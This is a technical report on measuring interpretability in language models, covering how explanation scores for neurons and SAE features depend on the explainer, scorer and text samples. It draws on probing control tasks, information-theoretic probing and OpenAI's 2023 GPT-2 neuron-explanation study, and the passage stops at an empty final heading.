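# Separating a Model's Interpretability from the Ability of the Model Explaining It

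## How one model's description becomes another model's interpretability score

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A large network has millions of these parts, too many for people to examine, so researchers have one model write the descriptions and usually have a model test them too. The test gives each description a score, and researchers average the scores to draw conclusions about the network. They consider a layer interpretable only if its parts get good descriptions.

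But a score may be low either because the part responds to nothing that fits in a sentence, or because the model that wrote the sentence missed a pattern that a more capable model, or a patient person, would have caught. This report uses four terms to distinguish these causes. The *subject model* is the network whose parts need describing. The *explainer* is the model or person that writes a description, and the *scorer* is the model or person that uses the description to predict when the part is active. The *instrument* is everything that produces a score apart from the subject model: the explainer, the scorer, the prompts, the collection of text, and the samples from it.

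### Neurons, activations and features

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, from early layers near the input to late layers near the output. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that takes in many numbers and outputs one.

That one number is the neuron's activation. It depends on both the token and its context, so the same neuron may give 8 on a word in one sentence and 0 on the same word in another. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say a description aims to approximate, in terms a person can follow, the function from input text to activation. Such a description leaves out the neuron's effect on the subject model's output, which is sometimes easier to describe than the text that activates the neuron. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features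 in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a unit in Google's Gemma 2 9B that pushes the model toward words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. To address this, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its first half converts a layer's activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its second half rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, and researchers hope that each feature responds to a single thing. One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied has about 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. The scoring procedure treats neurons and SAE features alike, so "feature" can mean either, or any other direction in a model's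 activations that someone wants to describe as one unit.

### From activating text to a score

EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes before it.

The procedure starts by running the subject model over a large body of text and recording where and how strongly the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text. A program then uses this record to pick the passages that the explainer will receive. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which introduced simulation scoring, used only the passages where the feature was most active. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 text samples and gave the explainer the top 20.

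The explainer then receives the passages with the active tokens marked. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, each passage is 32 tokens long, with the strength of each marked token listed after it, and the explainer is instructed to describe briefly what the passages have in common. For the "stop" feature, a good answer would be "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". EleutherAI points out that a description can be too broad or too narrow. "The word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall, meaning that it covers most of the places where the feature is active, but low precision, meaning that it also covers many places where the feature is inactive. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall.

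Next, the scorer receives the description and some passages without their activations, and predicts where the feature will be active. A program compares the predictions with the recorded activations, and the agreement between them is the *explanation score*. The scorer's passages have to differ from the explainer's because, as Oikarinen and colleagues warn, a description can fit the examples it was based on but no others.

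The score measures how well a chain of two models, working from a handful of passages, can reconstruct a list of numbers, so the procedure never measures interpretability directly.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

In *simulation* scoring, the scorer (here also called a simulator) predicts a strength for every token, typically from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Writing $a_i$ for the actual activation on token $i$, $c_i$ for the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ for their averages:

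$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score of 0 means they do no better than chance. In a small example with invented activations, the scoring text is two snippets, "We won't stop here" and "the bus stop closed", and for simplicity each word is one token.

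| | We | won't | stop | here | the | bus | stop | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the broad description the averages are 1 and 2.5. The top of the fraction comes to 60, and the sums under the two roots come to 56 and 150, so the score is 60 divided by 91.7, or 0.65. The accurate description scores 1.00. (The simulator guessed 10 where the truth was 8, but correlation ignores differences of scale.)

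The scores can change with the snippets or the simulator, even when the feature stays the same. Without the bus-stop snippet, the broad description also scores 1.00, because nothing in the remaining text exposes its fault. With both snippets but a simulator that overlooks the condition and marks every "stop", the accurate description scores 0.65, as the broad one did before.

The score also depends on which text is used for scoring. Most features are inactive on nearly all text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Researchers commonly address this with "top-and-random" sampling, which mixes the most strongly activating passages with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this method with two sanity checks. One makes a correct description too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, and the other makes it too broad. A sound metric should fall in both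 cases. Pearson correlation passed these checks, but top-and-random sampling did not. EleutherAI similarly objects that simulation favours broad descriptions, since a simulator that marks every occurrence of "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI counted about 24,000 prompt tokens to simulate five passages, compared with fewer than 800 for two alternative methods that it helped develop.

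One of these is *detection*, in which the scorer reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as being about positions in American football, in particular the tight end. The scorer should answer yes to a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no to one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Some researchers report the share of correct answers, and others report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure, so 0.6 is a poor detection score, although it would be a rather good simulation score. Detection is also less demanding than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to say which token activated the feature.

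*Fuzzing* restores that requirement. The scorer receives passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. In the football example, the marks should be around "tight end", not "about". A description that gets the topic right but the trigger wrong can score well on detection and still score poorly on fuzzing.

*Purity* comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, and it asks whether strong activations occur only where the described concept does. The scorer rates each passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if it is clearly there. A program throws away the passages rated 1, sorts the rest by how strongly they activate the feature, and works down the list. With $p_j$ for the precision and $r_j$ for the recall at step $j$, the score is the average precision:

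$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Suppose two passages contain the concept and come first and third in the sorted list. Recall rises to one half at the first passage, where precision is 1, and to 1 at the third, where precision is two thirds. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83. If the two passages had come first and second, the score would have been 1. Purity is low when a feature also responds to something its description leaves out. Puri and colleagues found many features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity.

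These methods agree only in part. Over 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Methods with the same name can also follow different procedures, so two papers that both report "simulation 0.6" may not have measured the same thing. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows Puri and colleagues on purity, including discarding the middle rating, but fuzzing varies more. For its wrong examples, Paulo and colleagues mark inactive tokens in passages that activate the feature, whereas *eleuther_fuzz*, the version on the public feature browser Neuronpedia, uses random tokens in passages that do not. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) define simulation token by token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. They also write that purity needs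 no language model, then a few pages later print the prompt for the model that does the rating. These two discrepancies may only be slips in writing up.

### The score as a sum

Educational testing has dealt with this kind of problem for decades. A pupil's mark on an essay depends on the pupil, but also on the question and on whoever marks it. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, writes such a mark as an overall average plus an effect for each of these, plus further terms for their combinations. An explanation score can take the same form:

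$$Y_{fesd} = \mu + F_f + E_e + S_s + D_d + (FE)_{fe} + \varepsilon_{fesd}$$

Here $Y$ is the score of feature $f$ with explainer $e$, scorer $s$ and text sample $d$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The feature effect $F_f$ is how far feature $f$ scores above or below that average, regardless of which explainer describes it. This is what people mean when they call a feature interpretable. The explainer effect $E_e$ is how much explainer $e$ raises or lowers scores overall, and $S_s$ and $D_d$ are the corresponding effects for scorers and samples. The *interaction* $(FE)_{fe}$ is how much better or worse explainer $e$ does on feature $f$ than the separate effects would predict. For example, an explainer that knows little chemistry loses more on chemistry features than on others. The last term, $\varepsilon$, contains noise and all the interactions that the formula leaves out.

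The scorer and sampling effects both appear in real data. When Paulo and colleagues kept a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as explainer but replaced the scorer, also a 70-billion-parameter model, with one of 8 billion, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. They also varied how the explainer's passages were sampled. One feature responds to "buffer" and to similar-looking words such as "Buffy". From the top activating passages alone, the explainer wrote a description about buffers that scored 0.74 on detection. From randomly chosen activating passages, it wrote a broader description that scored 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the top passages worked better, scoring 0.89, while random ones scored 0.54, barely above guessing. The best sampling method therefore depends on the feature, which is itself an interaction.

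In experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, choices about the instrument accounted for more of the spread in scores than the design of the SAE did. They fit a statistical model with separate effects for feature, text collection, sample, explainer and SAE design, but no interactions between them. The model can therefore capture overall differences in score between explainers, but not disagreement between explainers about which features are hard to explain.

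### Why one explainer is not enough

Suppose that a study uses a single explainer, number 1, and hold the scorer and the sample fixed. Leaving noise aside, each feature's score is then

$$Y_{f1} = (\mu + E_1) + \big[F_f + (FE)_{f1}\big]$$

up to a constant for the scorer and sample. The first bracket is the same for every feature, so it drops out of any comparison between features. The second does not split. If one feature outscores another by 0.20, the whole 0.20 may belong to the features. Or 0.125 may belong to the features and 0.075 to this explainer's particular trouble with the lower-scoring one. The data fit both accounts equally well.

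Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and devotes a section to the case where the single marker is an automated scoring engine. Scoring ten thousand features instead of a hundred would estimate the sum in the second bracket very precisely but would not show how it divides. Repeating the study with another lone explainer on other features does not help either, because every such study has the same ambiguity. In a one-explainer study, the apparently stable variation between features is the sum of the feature variance and the interaction variance, so the scores look like a more dependable property of the features than they are.

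The solution is a *crossed comparison*, in which at least two explainers each describe every feature, or every layer, being compared. Brennan notes that a smaller side study can be enough, so a team that has described a million features with one explainer might have a second one describe a few hundred of them. Each combination of explainer and feature or layer should also be scored more than once, on fresh samples of text. The Council of Europe explains, in a text on the same theory, that with only one score per combination, nobody can separate the interaction from measurement error.

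Even with crossing, the score still depends on the explainers. The feature effect is an average over the explainers a researcher includes, and it may change with a different set. Testing whether any model could describe a layer requires the best explainers available, while estimating what a cheap pipeline will deliver requires cheap ones.

### An invented table of two layers

Claims about layers have the same problem, because a layer's score is an average over its features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early layer scores 0.40 and a late layer 0.20 when a weak explainer describes their features, and a researcher concludes that later layers are less interpretable. A strong explainer then describes the same features, with the same scorer and text.

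| | Early layer | Late layer | Early minus late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak explainer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Strong explainer, the gap stays | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Strong explainer, most of the gap goes | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Strong explainer, the order reverses | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

If the strong explainer gives 0.55 and 0.35, both layers' scores rise by 0.15. The interaction is therefore zero, and the researcher's claim passes its first test.

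The stronger explainer raises the early layer's score by 0.15, to 0.55, and the late layer's by 0.30, to 0.50. Averaged over the two explainers, the layers differ by 0.125. The other 0.075 of the original 0.20 gap, more than a third, came from the weak explainer doing especially badly on the late layer. The claim that later layers are less interpretable still holds, but the difference is smaller than the original gap suggested.

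With scores of 0.50 and 0.55, the claim depends entirely on which explainer is used. Averaging over the two explainers would hide this, because the mean falls with depth, from 0.45 in the early layer to 0.375 in the late layer, although the better explainer's scores do not.

The weak explainer's row is identical in all three cases. Nothing in it could have told the researcher which one was coming.

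### Ceilings and rank order

In the middle case, where most of the gap disappears, the reason may simply be that scores have an upper limit. In principle the limit is 1, but in practice it is often lower, because an imperfect scorer makes mistakes even with a perfect description. Suppose no description can score above 0.60 with this scorer. The weak explainer then falls short of the limit by 0.20 on the early layer and 0.40 on the late one. If the strong explainer cuts each shortfall to a quarter of its size, the shortfalls become 0.05 and 0.10, and the scores become 0.55 and 0.50, which match the table.

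So the gap shrank from 0.20 to 0.05 even though the strong explainer had no particular advantage on late layers. It reduced both layers' shortfalls from the maximum score by the same proportion, and the early layer's score rose less because it had less room to rise. Measured by shortfall, the late layer is twice as far from the maximum as the early one under either explainer, so the interaction disappears. Measuring by shortfall has the opposite effect in the case where the gap stayed at 0.20. The strong explainer removed three quarters of the early layer's shortfall but only three eighths of the late layer's, so an interaction appears where the plain scores had none. A floor can also shrink differences, because an explainer so weak that everything it writes scores close to zero will make all layers look equally opaque.

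Psychologists run into the same problem. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that interactions can appear or disappear with the choice of scale, and that scales with floors and ceilings are among those at risk. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) give a rule, which they suspect experimental psychologists have forgotten, for telling which interactions are safe. An interaction is removable, and may be a product of the scale, if stretching or squeezing the scale can make it vanish without changing the order of the scores. Only interactions in which the order crosses over are not removable. The last case in the table is the only one of this kind. No order-preserving change of scale can turn 0.50 and 0.55 into a win for the early layer.

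That is a good reason to report rank order alongside the raw scores, including which layer comes first under each explainer and how closely two explainers agree on the ranking of features within a layer. Two explainers can give a layer the same average score but rank its features differently, if some features score higher under one explainer and others score lower. Ranks don't show how large the differences are. The strong explainer's scores of 0.55 and 0.35 rank the layers the same way as its scores of 0.55 and 0.50. Small differences can also change the ranking. A reversal of 0.05 could be an accident of which passages the program drew, so a claim that the order has flipped needs support from repeated samples.

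## An earlier version of the problem: probing classifiers that learn the task themselves

Researchers met the same ambiguity in a simpler tool before language models could write descriptions. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a word from the activations a network produces for it. Part of speech is the standard example. A researcher takes sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher trains the probe on some of these activations and their labels, keeping the network fixed, and then tests it on words in new sentences. If the probe labels them well, the researcher may conclude that the layer encodes part of speech.

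However, the probe may have trained on nearly a million labelled words, and most English words are not very ambiguous. A probe that could only identify each word could memorise one label per word and still get most labels right. High accuracy may therefore mean that the network has analysed the grammar, or only that it has preserved each word's identity and the probe has learned the labels itself.

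### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. "Run" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word from its activations and remembering which label goes with it. This is a *control task*. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

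$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with an input layer that represents each word alone and two further layers that take the rest of the sentence into account. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A multilayer probe puts one or more layers of hidden units in between, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the results in percent were:

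| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real labels and 21.6 points higher on random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of that capacity and barely lowered accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help.

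The case for larger probes is stronger on a second task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The multilayer probe scored 92.3 and the simplest probe 89.0, so the multilayer probe seems to read something about sentence structure that the simplest one can't. But it also scored 93.0 on the random version of the task, for a selectivity of −0.7, and selectivity alone doesn't show how much of the 3.3-point gain came from reading sentence structure and how much from the probe learning the task itself.

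### Two layers of ELMo, two rankings

Several earlier studies had found that probes label parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found this too, but selectivity was higher for the second layer.

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Linear probe, selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Multilayer probe, accuracy | 97.3 | 97.0 |
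| Multilayer probe, selectivity | 4.5 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. ELMo is the same in every row, so which layer seems to represent part of speech better depends on how it is measured. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses a word's identity to guess its part of speech, and that this identity is easier to recover from the first layer than the second because the first is closer to the input.

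The numbers fit this explanation, but they don't show that the second layer holds more grammar. The linear probe's score on random labels, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy, falls from 71.2 to 65.2 between the layers, while its score on real labels falls by 0.6. The second layer's lead in selectivity comes entirely from the probe memorising random labels less well there. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer is better.

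Two probes read both layers, so the table is also a small crossed comparison. Under either score, the layers come in the same order with both probes, so the reversal comes from changing the score, not the probe. The accuracy gap between layers is half as large with the stronger probe, 0.3 points instead of 0.6, but a ceiling effect could also explain this because the scores are so close to 100. On the dependency task, where scores have more room to rise, the gap shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.0. Selectivity on that task does depend on the probe. It is higher for the second layer with the multilayer probe (1.4 against −1.0) and higher for the first layer with the simple probe (6.7 against 6.2). The paper's text says that the second layer is more selective for every probe, but its table has this exception, though the 0.5-point lead is small enough to be due to chance.

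Researchers still use control tasks on newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's inflection, such as past tense, and for its lexeme, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked". Linear probes on the English models identified the lexeme with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers and less in later ones, but selectivity for lexemes was near zero in every layer. Selectivity for inflection stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Li and Subramani conclude that the early success with lexemes mostly reflects surface correlations. They may be right, but selectivity could be near zero even in a layer that groups words by meaning, because a written word nearly always has a single lexeme, which makes the real labels about as easy to memorise as the random ones.

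One way around this is to test the probe on words that were not in its training data, where memorised labels don't help. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits its data so that training and test sets share no words, or no word sequences when the task concerns sequences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that this kind of split makes a control task unnecessary for its probes.

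### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be weak. They defined the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations $R$ reduce uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains for an ideal predictor that has seen them. A real probe $q$ can only do as well as the ideal or worse, so what it achieves is a lower bound:

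$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The most accurate predictor gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. On this view, the choice between "the layer encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is "a false dichotomy". If a probe labels a word correctly by identifying the word, then the activations contain the word's identity, which is information about its part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. A control task gives each word a single random label, which removes all ambiguity, whereas an English word such as "love" may be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language partly consists of remembering words. The multilayer probe had found ELMo's second layer no better than a baseline without learned context, and they answer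 that a stronger probe is needed. If a linear probe does find a difference, it shows only that the information is easier to reach.

Their definition has the awkward consequence that a network's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, provided that different sentences always produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption. When it holds, an ideal reader could work backwards from the activations to the sentence, so no information is lost. None is gained either, because the activations are calculated from the sentence, and by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a sentence can produce something more informative about the label than the sentence itself. The same argument applies to any layer that keeps sentences distinct, so any two such layers hold equal amounts of information, and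 comparing them on this measure will always give a tie. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the representations.

Real probes are far from perfect. In theory, the activations of BERT, a Google model from 2018, carry at least as much information as word vectors that ignore context. The team trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but in six of eleven languages they still measured less information about part of speech in BERT's activations than in the word vectors. In Turkish the difference was 0.13 bits. The team attributes this to limited training data. They also concede that researchers who prefer simple probes may really want "ease of extraction", and they urge others to define it.

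In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) took up that task and called the earlier conclusion "rather unintuitive". They replaced the ideal reader with one that learns from limited data. For such a reader, processing a sentence can help, and extra input can do harm. With very little training data, a reader given BERT's activations predicted worse than one that ignored the input and relied on label frequencies.

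### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed a measure that includes the reader's effort. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, a label to which it gives probability 0.5 takes one bit to send, and a label to which it gives probability 0.9 takes only 0.15. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message also has to include the bits needed for Bob to get one.

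In their *online code*, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the result to send the next batch, which takes the total to 0.2%. They retrain on everything sent so far, and the total roughly doubles each time until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels, $n_1$ labels in the first batch, and $q_b$ the probe trained on all the batches before batch $b$, the length of the whole message is

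$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the activations and the label of word $j$, and $S$ is the number of batches. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe finds it early and the later batches are cheap. If the probe has to memorise every word, they stay expensive for longer. A second method charges for the probe's weights directly, and it ranked the layers in the same way. These are its results on ELMo, with a large multilayer probe:

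| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random labels (%) | Message length, real / random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| First contextual | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

On the input layer, accuracy is higher for random labels than for real ones, because a layer without context can't tell the noun "love" from the verb, and random labels never require it to. By message length, the random labels were still harder to learn. Message length is also more stable than accuracy. Changing only the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of the two contextual layers, from 97.48 against 97.31 to 97.38 against 97.48, while their message lengths stayed well apart.

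Description length agrees with accuracy in ranking ELMo's first layer above its second, since the real labels take fewer bits to encode from the first layer. But the random labels take 385 kilobits more than the real ones on the first layer and 509 more on the second, so subtracting one from the other, as selectivity does, would again put the second layer ahead. The first ranking measures how easily a probe gets part of speech from a layer, while the second measures how much easier that is than getting an arbitrary fact about each word. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) similarly treats control tasks as a way to address one confound, memorisation, and description length as a way to address another, effort.

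### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition of information. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the average surprise of the best predictor in that set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

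The *usable information* in $X$ about $Y$ is how much that uncertainty falls when the reader receives $X$ instead of nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. To add invented numbers, suppose the opponent is equally likely to attack from the north or the south, and each message states which. Before reading, there is one bit of uncertainty. A reader with unlimited computing power can break the cipher and remove all of it, so the encrypted message has one bit of mutual information with the direction of attack, the same as the plain text. A reader who can't break the cipher still has even odds after reading, so the message gives that reader no usable information. If someone decrypts it, that reader gains the full bit. Decryption therefore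 creates usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it can't create mutual information.

The layers of a network may similarly turn a sentence into a form from which a simple predictor can extract the grammar. In the special case where $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information becomes mutual information, the quantity that Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate.

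Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, returned to ELMo with this definition, using linear probes as the reader. In the usual comparison, the first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the input layer, and the second provided 0.16. They then gave the probe the input layer's word vector alongside the activations, so that a layer was no longer penalized for dropping the word's identity. The figures rose to 0.22 and 0.20, which cut the first layer's lead by about half. For a linear reader, then, the explanation from 2019 was partly right. Word identity accounts for much of the difference between the layers, but the first layer still leads once it is taken into account.

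The same correction changed how part-of-speech information varied with depth in RoBERTa, a later model with twelve contextual layers. In the usual comparison, this information declined in the later layers. After the correction, the part of it that the word alone doesn't reveal remained available much deeper into the network. The correction did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

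### A reader that finds structure everywhere

A more powerful reader can also make a trend across layers disappear for a bad reason. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher trains a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps parts of the mapped activations between inputs, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The map has the same role as the probe, and researchers usually keep it linear.

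The team proved that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions such as every layer keeping inputs distinct. They also trained maps on a small three-layer network that took two pairs of inputs and decided whether the pairs either both matched or both differed. For two of the three algorithms tested, linear maps did substantially worse on the third layer than on the earlier ones. Flexible maps did almost perfectly on all three layers.

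Taken alone, that result suggests that the third layer was hard only for a weak reader, but the strong reader may have computed some of what it seemed to find there. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. On a task about names in sentences, they matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained language models. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, so testing on new material exposes at least some of the reader's own contribution. Sutter and colleagues say the probing literature never solved the trade-off between a reader's complexity and its accuracy, and they advise settling it case by case.

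Work from 2026 doesn't settle it either. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on the definition by Xu and colleagues. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops another measure for observers with limited computing power, intended for choosing training data.

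### Relative to a reader, or to the best one

This debate leaves two positions on interpretability, and both apply to written explanations. The first is that interpretability is always relative to a stated reader. A layer's explanation score is then incomplete unless the explainer, the scorer and the text are specified, just as usable information is undefined without $\mathcal{V}$. A score from a stronger explainer doesn't correct the old one, because it measures a different relation. This position suits someone who has to rely on a particular tool and wants to know what that tool will miss. Its drawback is that "later layers are less interpretable" can be true for one reader and false for another.

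The other position is that interpretability is what the best possible reader would find. Every actual score is then a lower bound, so a researcher with several explainers should keep the highest score for each feature instead of the average. A low score shows only that nobody has found a good description yet. *Excess Separability* (2026) similarly argues that a negative probe result is weak evidence that the property is absent.

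Under the best-reader position, all layers that keep sentences distinct tie when probes are the readers. Short written explanations avoid this tie. A probe can store a separate label for each of thousands of words, but a sentence can't, so even the best explainer couldn't describe a feature that responds to thousands of unrelated words. (An explainer can still supply a plausible pattern from its own knowledge, which is why researchers have built controls for written explanations too.) Without a limit on length, the tie returns, because a description could spell out the subject model's arithmetic, and a scorer able to carry it out would predict every activation perfectly.

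So the best-reader position also has to specify its reader, at least by fixing the length of the description and the ability of the scorer. Then only the explainer can improve, and the position becomes testable. The scores for each layer should level off as explainers get better. If they level off at different values, the difference is due to the layers, at least for that description length and scorer. If the gap is still shrinking with each better explainer, nobody yet knows how much of it will remain.

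## OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2: stronger explainers, larger subjects, later layers

The claim that later layers are less interpretable comes in large part from a study that OpenAI published on May 9, 2023. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the descriptions' scores fell from the early layers to the late ones. They also ran separate experiments on the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model, which provide early evidence on how much of a low score is due to the explainer.

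GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Explainers have become much better since, so a 2023 score is a poor guide to what a current explainer would score on the same neuron.

### GPT-4 as explainer and simulator

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reran OpenAI's code with different prompts. They write that the OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and gave GPT-4 the five on which a neuron was most active. Atkinson and Feucht give different figures, 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. *大语言模型的解释*, a Chinese summary that quotes the method at length, adds that a program rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and set negative ones to 0. GPT-4 received a few worked examples from other neurons, then the excerpts, with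 one token per line and its rescaled activation beside it.

GPT-4 was also the simulator. For each token, it assigned a probability to every number from 0 to 10, and the prediction was the probability-weighted average, so even odds on 0 and 10 would give a prediction of 5. The resulting correlation scores make the fit look better than it is, because predictions with a correlation of $r$ account for only $r^2$ of the variance, even after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore means 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.15 means about 2%.

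A description can also predict a neuron's activations without capturing what matters to the rest of the network. To check for this, the team replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the subject model's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for this *ablation score*:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

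Here $m(x)$ is the subject model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activation of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation. AvgJSD is the average over tokens of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The score is 1 if using the simulated activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as fixing the neuron at $\mu$ does.

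Ablation scores rose with correlation scores on average, and the team mostly used correlation because it takes much less compute. But the two scores agreed only loosely. According to *大语言模型的解释*, explanations with a correlation score of 0.9 had average ablation scores of only 0.3 on random text and 0.6 on top-and-random text.

The team also worried that GPT-4 might write explanations that it could use but people couldn't. However, human raters preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

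### Low scores, even for explanations by people

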